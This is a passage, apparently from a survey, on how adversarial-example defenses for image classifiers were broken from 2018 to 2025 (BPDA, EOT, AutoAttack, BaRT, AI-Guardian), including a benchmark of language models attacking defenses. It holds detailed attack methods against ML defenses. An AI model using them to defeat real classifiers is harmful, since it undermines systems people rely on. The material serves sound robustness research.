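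The method depends on the filter working exactly as designed. If the loop returns only an approximate match, it may change the attacker's image and undo the attack.

### The nine ICLR defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed security only against black-box attackers. One of the nine, on the nearest-neighbor detector described above, proposed a way to study adversarial examples rather than a defense.

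Thermometer encoding, another of the defenses, by Buckman and colleagues, breaks each color value into a row of ones and zeros. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resized and padded pictures at random. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) and *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) purified pictures with generative models. The table compares the accuracy under attack that the developers measured with the accuracy under the new attacks.

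| Defense | Data | Gradient problem | Developers' figure | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Total variance minimization and quilting | ImageNet | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
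| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 92% to 99% | 55% |

Thermometer encoding was based on the theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. With ten levels, a color value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth it exceeds. These digits can't be adjusted smoothly, so Buckman and colleagues designed a special attack for them, and the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against it at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. Accuracy fell to 1% at half that limit and to 0% at the full limit, no better than for an ordinary network.

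With adversarial training added, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. A network with adversarial training but no encoding did considerably better. The encoded network's training examples came from the weaker attack, so they did not prepare it for a stronger one.

Guo and colleagues originally tested their transformations against an attacker unaware of them. Breaking the full set took both new techniques. EOT alone defeated cropping and rescaling, and BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in, defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. The attack on total variance minimization and quilting combined the two techniques. It made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label for every picture, at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered. They noted that quilting might hold up better if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked, but that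 would make the defense depend on a secret method.

Xie and colleagues had come closest to finding the attack that broke their defense. They enlarged each image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 331, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. They acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but called this "computationally impossible" and thought the search might not converge. They instead tested an attacker who used 21 fixed patterns.

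Their own results suggested that the defense would fail against an attacker who sampled more patterns. Carlini and Wagner's attack left 97% accuracy when the attacker ignored the padding or assumed one fixed pattern. With 21 patterns, the same network's accuracy was 63%, and a one-step attack lowered it to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to those 21 patterns. EOT draws new patterns at every step. As in an opinion poll, how accurate the average is depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of possible patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Combined with adversarial training, the same defense had come second among 107 entries in a 2017 contest, where it faced 156 attacks.

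PixelDefend was based on the argument that adversarial pictures lie outside the region of natural ones. Its generative model, PixelCNN, estimates how likely each color value is, given the pixels before it. The defense goes through the picture value by value and replaces each one with the most likely value within 16 steps of the original. Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by unrolling this procedure into one deep network, but after about ten hours of computing, the attack returned 100 pictures identical to the originals. The gradient had vanished, so the attack had not tried any perturbations. They nevertheless cited this as evidence that adversarial examples for the system were hard to find, though they also released their code and invited others to try. BPDA made the unrolling unnecessary. The attacker ran PixelDefend as usual on the forward pass, treated it as the identity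 function on the backward pass, and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%.

### Defense-GAN, the partial exception

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture resembling the training data. Given an input x, the defense uses gradient descent to look for the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖², taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. It then passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this loop made the defense hard to attack, because an attacker would have to carry the gradient back through every step. They reported that accuracy under a one-step attack was 98.8% when the defense took 200 descent steps and 94.7% when it took 25.

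Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the principle was sound. Using reparameterization, they searched for pictures that the generator could produce itself:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

This has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's ordinary objective, with G(z) in place of x′. The search succeeded for every picture, taking less than a minute for each. The average perturbation was only 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the pictures the generator can make, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass them to the classifier unchanged.

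The actual Defense-GAN's gradient descent rarely found the exact z, so it shifted the adversarial pictures slightly, often enough to stop them from fooling the classifier. Only BPDA worked on the real system, and it succeeded just 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%.

Carlini presented the incomplete attack on Defense-GAN as an open challenge in a 2018 conference talk. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues solved it in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They again searched among the generator's own pictures, but added small random noise to each candidate and required it to fool the classifier on average, as in EOT. The resulting pictures could withstand the small shifts that Defense-GAN introduced. Accuracy fell to 3% under the same limit on the perturbation, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended, which showed that Defense-GAN had kept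 some accuracy in 2018 only because the attack was incomplete.

### Why adversarial training survived

The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, training looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε

The inner part attacks each training picture, using PGD to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. The trained network is an ordinary one with no filter, randomness or loop, so attackers can still use its gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks at the 0.031 limit and could not disprove the original claim.

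An attacker can differentiate Mądry and colleagues' network. Guo and colleagues had considered this a weakness, but it made the network's measured robustness believable. Mądry and colleagues had trained and tested the network against an attack that worked, and they reported the modest result. The other defense that held up, by Na and colleagues, claimed even lower accuracy, 16% at half the usual limit, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%. The 16% claim held up because Na and colleagues had measured it with a strong attack.

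Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult to apply at ImageNet scale, and that training against l-infinity perturbations gives only limited protection against other kinds. But putting the PixelDefend filter in front of an adversarially trained network did not make it measurably more robust.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is a sign that the attack has malfunctioned, because a working attack could not have produced it.

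1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack could always take the same single step and stop, so under the same size limit it should never do worse. If it does, it has probably got stuck. Xie and colleagues' figures of 32.8% for a one-step attack and 63% for Carlini and Wagner's iterative one fit this pattern, though the comparison is loose because the iterative attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

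2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows and can ignore the rest. Samangouei and colleagues attacked one of their classifiers in a single step with full access to Defense-GAN and left 98.8% accuracy. The same kind of attack, computed on a substitute network, left 93.1%. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on another network left 67% accuracy, against 80% for the white-box attack.

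3. An attack with no size limit still fails on some pictures. Such an attacker could replace the panda with a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero. Against Defense-GAN, Carlini and Wagner's attack with no limit fooled the strongest classifier less than 5% of the time.

4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. In the two-pixel example, about one random change in 12 flips the class when each pixel may move by up to 0.08, while the plain gradient attack never succeeds.

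5. A larger limit does not bring more success. Every perturbation allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so success cannot fall and should rise clearly when the limit does. The plain attack on the two pixels fails at every limit, because it never moves.

Some of these signs were already visible in the developers' own tables, and checking for them takes much less work than designing a new attack. But masked gradients don't always produce these signs, so a defense that shows none of them may still be weak.

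The signs also helped check one of Athalye and colleagues' own attacks. One of the seven broken defenses, Stochastic Activation Pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network and averages the answers over many runs. Carlini had rebuilt it for the 2018 study without the averaging, so he had to sample twice as many units as the design prescribed to get the published accuracy on clean pictures. This weakened the defense, and the study reported 0% accuracy for the weakened version.

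Two years later, Carlini and Guneet Dhillon, the lead developer of the defense, corrected the mistake together. Against the proper version of the defense, the 2018 attack produced the intended wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking and tried adversarial examples made on the undefended network. These succeeded 70% of the time, so the white-box attack had to be faulty. They switched to BPDA, running the defense forward with its random pruning but computing gradients as if there were no pruning, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. This confirmed the original verdict on the defense, despite the flawed experiment behind it. They could discover the error only because both teams had published their code.

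## 2018 to 2025: new defenses, the same errors in testing

By mid-2018, researchers could explain most of the failures and had tools for exposing new ones, but developers kept proposing defenses that failed in the same ways. At first they usually skipped adaptive attacks. Later most of them tried them but carried them out badly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defenses.

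### Two denoisers and a set of guidelines

Two defenses at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference, cleaned pictures before classifying them. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) replaced randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly in regions that mattered little to the classifier, and then smoothed the result. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to remove the perturbation. Ordinary denoisers leave a little of the perturbation, which the classifier's layers amplify. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their denoiser to make the classifier respond to the cleaned picture as it did to the picture before the attack. Their defense won the 2017 contest in which Xie and colleagues' random resizing came second.

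Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced both defenses to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with changes of at most 4/255, a stricter limit than either original paper had considered. The guided denoiser was differentiable and had no randomness, so they ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together and got their chosen label every time. For pixel deflection they needed BPDA, and they got their chosen label for 97% of images, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in nine runs out of ten.

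Liao and colleagues had claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but their white-box attacker knew about the classifier and not the denoiser. They acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner called this kind of attacker "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini replied that an oblivious attacker is extremely weak, and that the 2017 study had included it only to show that some detectors failed even against it. A serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place, and even a black-box attacker may know which one.

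Carlini and colleagues repeated this point in their 2019 guidelines, which other researchers could help edit. They advised developers to try as hard as possible to break a defense once they had finished it. Running the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defenses. Developers should ask why their defense stops an existing attack, then use the answer to change the attack. The guidelines also apply to attackers. If a defense claims to withstand perturbations up to an l2 size of 1.5, an attack that exceeds this limit doesn't refute the claim, even if it shows that the defense has little practical use.

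### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how their own defense differed.

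ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, is an input transformation much like those Athalye and colleagues had already broken. It deletes a random share of the pixels, fills the gaps by matrix estimation (inferring missing entries of a table from the pattern of the others), and passes the result to a classifier trained on such reconstructions. Yang and colleagues tested it thoroughly, using BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in and restarting the attack from several random points. They also tried black-box attacks and designed two adaptive attacks of their own. Both adaptive attacks did significantly worse than plain BPDA, so Yang and colleagues should have recognized that they were poor attacks.

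ME-Net's original evaluation did not use EOT to average over the random deletions, and restarting the attack doesn't make up for that, because every new run has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original attack on CIFAR-10, which left the standard version with 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained version with 50%. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same kind of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it weaker, probably because the training examples came from the weak attack, as with thermometer encoding.

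Tramèr and colleagues also looked for the source of the remaining 15%. The main reconstruction method did almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where its output was nearly identical to the picture with the pixels missing. When they removed the whole transformation and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, and the transformation added little.

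The mistake in the second case is harder to see. Yin and colleagues trained ten detectors for CIFAR-10, one for each label. Each detector learned to give a high score to pictures of its own class and a low score to all others, including adversarial ones. In one version of the defense, an ordinary classifier proposes a label, and the system rejects the picture if that label's detector gives it too low a score. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to survive because it was simple and had no obvious gradient masking, and because Yin and colleagues had designed an attack specifically for it.

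Their attack first made the classifier answer wrongly. It then tried to get past the detectors by increasing

max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

which is the highest score from any detector except that of the true label y. But only the detector for the proposed label matters. Suppose the picture shows a horse, the classifier now answers "truck", and the highest of the other scores comes from the ship detector. The attack will then spend its limited perturbation on looking more like a ship, and the truck detector will still reject the picture. The loss goes up without bringing the attack any closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, and even a perfect search for its maximum may fail.

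Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing a target label t in advance. Their attack pushed the classifier just far enough to output t, then raised only hₜ, the detector score for that label. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of natural pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In the other version of the defense, where the highest detector score decides the label, it fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered these figures by only one point. Because of this and the simplicity of the defense, they had some confidence that their figures were close to the true values.

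### What AutoAttack standardized

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even developers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and concluded that the field needed a test that worked without manual tuning. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

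Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and a poorly chosen size can make the attack fail. The improved versions start with steps of twice the limit ε and check their progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far.

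The second version also uses a new loss. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the true label. Its gradient shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per label, and multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its answers. But p may then be so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD stops working. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio:

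−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the true label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If a classifier scores the true label 12 and two others 9 and 2, the ratio is −3/10. Multiplying all three scores by 100 gives −300/1,000, which is the same ratio. The ratio is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

The remaining two attacks work differently from PGD, so they can succeed in some cases where it fails. One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture.

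Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it measured lower accuracy than the developers had, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10%. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, and the two can differ.

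They differ because a standard attack doesn't adapt to how each defense works. AutoAttack computes fresh perturbations for every model, but its procedure has stayed the same since 2020. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defenses they attacked, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to a detector. Croce and Hein themselves offered it only as a minimal test.

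RobustBench excludes defenses that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization on each input, because AutoAttack can give inaccurate results on them. This rules out many of the input transformations of 2017 and 2018. AutoAttack does sometimes work on such defenses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that it was very effective against some randomized groups of classifiers. The same paper describes severe gradient masking in fully differentiable models, so checking for obviously non-differentiable parts, such as JPEG compression, is not enough to rule out masking.

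### Defenses that adapt at test time

An ordinary classifier applies the same fixed weights to every picture, while an adaptive test-time defense runs a small optimization for each one, either to clean the picture or to adjust the network. ("Adaptive" here describes the defense, not the attack.) Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four made the underlying classifier less robust. The nine defenses also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower.

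The slowest defense cleaned each picture until the classifier gave similar answers for two altered copies of it. Its developers reported 51% accuracy under a one-step attack computed on the unprotected classifier. The simplest form of BPDA uses only the gradient at the final cleaned picture, so Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate pictures as well. Their attack reduced accuracy to 3.7% after 1,000 steps.

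Another defense altered each picture to make the classifier more confident of its current answer. This almost never changes the answer, so it rarely corrects mistakes. But it makes the classifier report high confidence for nearly every input, which gives attacks that rely on confidence little information. The developers measured 79% accuracy. Croce and colleagues used an attack that looks only at the final label and measured 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the defense.

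Some developers got misleading results from AutoAttack. They ran it on the unprotected classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting pictures. By default, when AutoAttack fails on a picture, it returns the original. The underlying classifiers had adversarial training and resisted most attacks, so most of the "adversarial" test pictures were clean. In one such test, a defense had 60.9% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for its underlying classifier. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred strongly perturbed pictures, including those that had not fooled the underlying classifier, the defense's accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the underlying classifier's. The developers of a different defense measured 68% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and they should have been suspicious that a single, older attack lowered accuracy more.

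Croce and colleagues still regard test-time defenses as promising. They recommend using several black-box attacks to check that a defense is more robust than the classifier it protects. They also point out that an adaptive attack should do better than a non-adaptive one, whereas two of the nine papers had reported it doing worse.

### AI-Guardian, Sabre and an ensemble

Defenses with similar problems still got through review at leading security conferences. AI-Guardian appeared at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy with a claimed robustness of 98%. Its developers trained a classifier f to label ordinary pictures correctly, but to give a different, secretly assigned label whenever a picture carried a secret pattern. The system adds the pattern to every input and then translates the answer back:

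t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z

answer = P⁻¹(f(t(x)))

The binary mask M determines which pixels to keep, the pattern Z fills the others, and P reassigns the labels. The attacker has f and may query the whole system for its scores, but doesn't know M, Z or P.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three. The mask M hides a pixel if changing that pixel leaves the scores unchanged, so recovering M for a 28 × 28 MNIST digit takes 785 queries. Recovering the reassignment P takes no queries, because training makes each label unusually easy to turn into the one P secretly assigns to it, and an attacker can see this by attacking f. With M and P known, gradient descent finds the pattern Z that reproduces the system's scores. Each step worked on all 100 models that Carlini trained to test it. On the developers' own models, the full attack produced the intended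 wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. The 2019 guidelines had said that a defense should not depend on a secret that queries can reveal.

Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture. For the defense to be that robust, the classifier would have had to learn to recognize pictures from their edges.

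Sabre, from the same conference a year later, filters a picture's frequencies and reconstructs the input. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found clear signs of gradient masking in the evaluation and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced accuracy under attack to 0%. The developers then added a component not described in their paper. It contained a second bug, and changing one more line reduced accuracy to below the baseline. They revised the code twice more. Carlini broke the third version by disabling one line during the attack, and the fourth by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

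"Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, looked more convincing. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, takes label scores from several layers of one network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and uses the third-highest for each label, so no single layer can determine the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with AutoAttack and also showed that an unlimited attack aimed at "cat" on a blank picture produced cat-like features. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce such features, whereas attacks on networks with masked gradients usually produce meaningless noise.

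Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began by testing the test. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original attack on this altered network. It found only 60% of the examples, so it was too weak to support the original claim. They then built a stronger attack, one change at a time, with a limit of 8/255:

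| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the defense's randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average helped the attack most on CIFAR-10. Images made by attacking this modified network also fooled the real defense, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient. Cat-like perturbations were poor evidence of robustness, because although many robust networks produce them, a barely robust network can too.

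The re-evaluation also had a bug at first, which Fort discovered. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times what the defense allowed. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a program that shared no code with the attack.

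### Automating the attacks

By this time, breaking a defense seldom took new ideas, so AI might be able to do it. GPT-4 had written all the code for the attack on AI-Guardian in 2023, but Carlini had told it what to implement. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break defenses on their own. The researchers searched almost all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years, narrowed them down to 211 distinct defenses with public code, and got the code for 46 to run. Several had more than one implementation, which gave 51 test cases. They added 24 defenses that others had rewritten as tidy teaching exercises.

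The AI agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to return perturbed versions of the images within the usual limits. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its normal level. In March 2025, the best model on the exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defenses, 11 of 51 (21%), and 54% of the exercises. Far more capable models have since replaced both.

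The benchmark also recorded where the attempts failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in a form it could attack, and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. Some failures were ordinary software problems, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Others repeated errors that people had made in 2017. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable filter with an invented gradient unrelated to the filter. When a gradient was technically valid but didn't help the attack, the model never found the cause.

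Automated attacks that take little effort would matter because so few defenses get an independent test. Akhtar and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial attacks and defenses between their 2018 survey and their 2021 one. Carlini and colleagues report that later analysis had shown just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. They observe that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. Researchers therefore have little reason to check one particular defense, and its developers' own test may remain the only one.

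### Recurring errors

Every case in the table is one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated. The results are for CIFAR-10, except those for the sparse Fourier transform, which its developers tested on MNIST digits.

| Error | Defense and what went wrong | Developers' result | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the wrong loss | *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* picks the label whose fixed reference point is nearest to the network's output. The developers' attack used cross-entropy instead of that distance. | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% |
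| Too few steps | *Ensemble Diversity* trains several networks to disagree. The developers ran PGD for 10 steps, but it needed about 250. | 48% accuracy | 10% with more and larger steps; 0% with repeats and a second type of attack |
| Part of the defense left out of the attack | *Robust Sparse Fourier Transform* keeps only a picture's strongest frequencies. The developers computed their attacks without this filter. | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough, about the same as with no defense |
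| No check of the warning signs | *Error Correcting Codes* combines many two-way classifiers. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture plain grey. | 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 | Under 5% |
| Adversarial training with a weak attack | *k-Winners-Take-All* deliberately makes the network's output jump, so the gradients used in training were useless too. | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |

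## 2019 to 2022: randomness, theory and defenses with proofs

Each of these failures involved a particular defense, so developers could still hope that a better transformation would resist attacks. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups studied what transformations could achieve in principle. They found reasons to doubt that adding more randomness or rejecting suspicious inputs would help, but one form of preprocessing had a proof of robustness.

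### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that combining two or three weak defenses gave little protection. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) presents BaRT, a defense with a pool of 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling, zooming and color changes. BaRT picks up to ten of them and applies them in random order, each with random settings. By the formula in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), picking ten of 25 in order gives about 12 trillion sequences, even before the settings vary. Raff and colleagues could defeat each transformation on its own every time, but they expected hardly any perturbation to survive so many combinations.

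Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with an adaptive attack that was strong for its time. The attack combined PGD with EOT, using up to 40 random draws per step, and for BPDA they trained neural networks to imitate the transformations. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the results on ImageNet. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 0%. With ten transformations, the network had 65% accuracy on clean pictures and 36% under attack. An earlier network with adversarial training had kept 1.5% accuracy under attack, so they reported a 24-fold improvement. Targeted attacks on the ten-transformation version never succeeded.

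Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. NVIDIA counted this in the defense's favor and compared it to cryptography, where a defense only has to make attacks require too much computation to attempt. But the computing time was specific to the attack used, and a better one could need much less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) pointed out that the original tests also included no black-box attacks, so nobody could check whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, which would have been a sign of masked gradients.

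In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT because its developers could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 16/255. The attacks in the table all used PGD and EOT, and differed only in how they computed gradients through the transformations.

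| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 87% |
| Imitation networks, as in the original test | 52% | 65% |
| Identity function | 36% | 41% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, imitation networks elsewhere | 25% | 26% |

The imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations on the backward pass. This was partly because each output pixel depended only on input pixels at most ten places away, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther in a picture 224 pixels wide. The networks had also trained on untransformed pictures, but during an attack they received pictures that earlier transformations had already altered. Most of the transformations were differentiable, so an attacker could have used their exact gradients instead.

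Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defense of this kind. They used 33 differentiable transformations and searched automatically for the settings that best withstood attack. On Imagenette, this version had 89% accuracy on clean pictures, 85% under AutoAttack with EOT, 71% under PGD with EOT, and 6% under a new attack.

The older attack had failed because its gradients were too noisy. The attacker can average only a limited number of random draws at each step, and if their gradients differ greatly, the average may still point in a poor direction. The new attack averaged the network's raw scores across draws and then computed a single loss, instead of averaging a separate loss for each draw. It gave less weight to the parts of the gradient that varied most from draw to draw, and it used momentum, which carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. Without momentum,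 the attack left accuracy at 51%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps. AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops as soon as a picture fools the classifier once, and the same picture may not fool it on the next random draw.

The 12 trillion sequences therefore gave little protection by themselves. The gradients differed so much between draws that the attack was slow and the defense was hard to train. Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training with 50 attack steps per picture, but the attack was too weak to improve the network much. On Imagenette, accuracy under attack rose only from 6% to 9%, compared with 37% for Mądry and colleagues' method without transformations. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 30% to 41%, still below the 45% for that method.

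Some researchers still trusted BaRT. Four months after the re-evaluation, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) described it as one of the few defenses to withstand attacks designed for it.

### Why training removes the protection

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, looked for a weakness that all random transformations share. They first repeated earlier attacks without EOT. The original attack on Guo and colleagues' transformations always succeeded, using 30,000 gradients per picture. An ordinary attack, without EOT and with smaller steps, succeeded 99% of the time with 1,000. Against Xie and colleagues' random resizing, an ordinary attack always succeeded with 200 gradients. An ordinary attack gets a new random draw at each step, so over many steps it averages out a modest amount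 of randomness. EOT helped only against stronger randomness, such as heavy noise.

Strong randomness causes a different problem, because a classifier makes more mistakes on heavily altered pictures. Developers usually respond by training it on transformed pictures until its accuracy recovers. If F is the classifier and t is the transformation with random settings θ, the training aims for

F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every picture x and every θ

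Gao and colleagues call this property invariance. If it held perfectly, F would give the same answers with or without the transformation, so the attacker could leave the transformation out and attack F alone. The transformation can protect F only while it still changes F's answers.

They illustrated this with "pictures" that consist of a single number x. For one class, x follows a bell curve centered on +1, and for the other, a bell curve centered on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers according to the sign of x, and an attacker may shift x by up to ε. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these results:

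| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Boundary moved to fit the new data | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Majority vote over many random draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Adding the random number shifts both classes to the right, so the classifier mislabels many members of the −1 class. Members of the +1 class are now farther from the boundary and harder to flip. A larger share of the correct answers therefore survives an attack, but there are fewer correct answers. Moving the boundary restores some of the lost accuracy and removes some of the added robustness. The vote averages out the randomness, which restores the rest of the accuracy and brings back the original classifier.

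Gao and colleagues measured robustness by the last column, a measure that favors a defense that makes extra mistakes on clean inputs. By the usual measure, robust accuracy over all inputs, this defense never did better than no defense. They proved that, in this setting, robustness strictly decreases as invariance increases. The proof does not extend to image classifiers, so they also tested the idea experimentally.

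In the main experiment, they attacked an Imagenette classifier behind BaRT before and after training it on transformed pictures. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the system answered by majority vote over 500 runs. Training raised accuracy on clean pictures above 90% but also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. They used at most six transformations per picture because training with more took too much computation. Results were similar when they replaced BaRT's transformations with random noise. With heavy noise, targeted attacks almost never worked before the classifier was trained on noisy pictures, but they succeeded much more often afterward.

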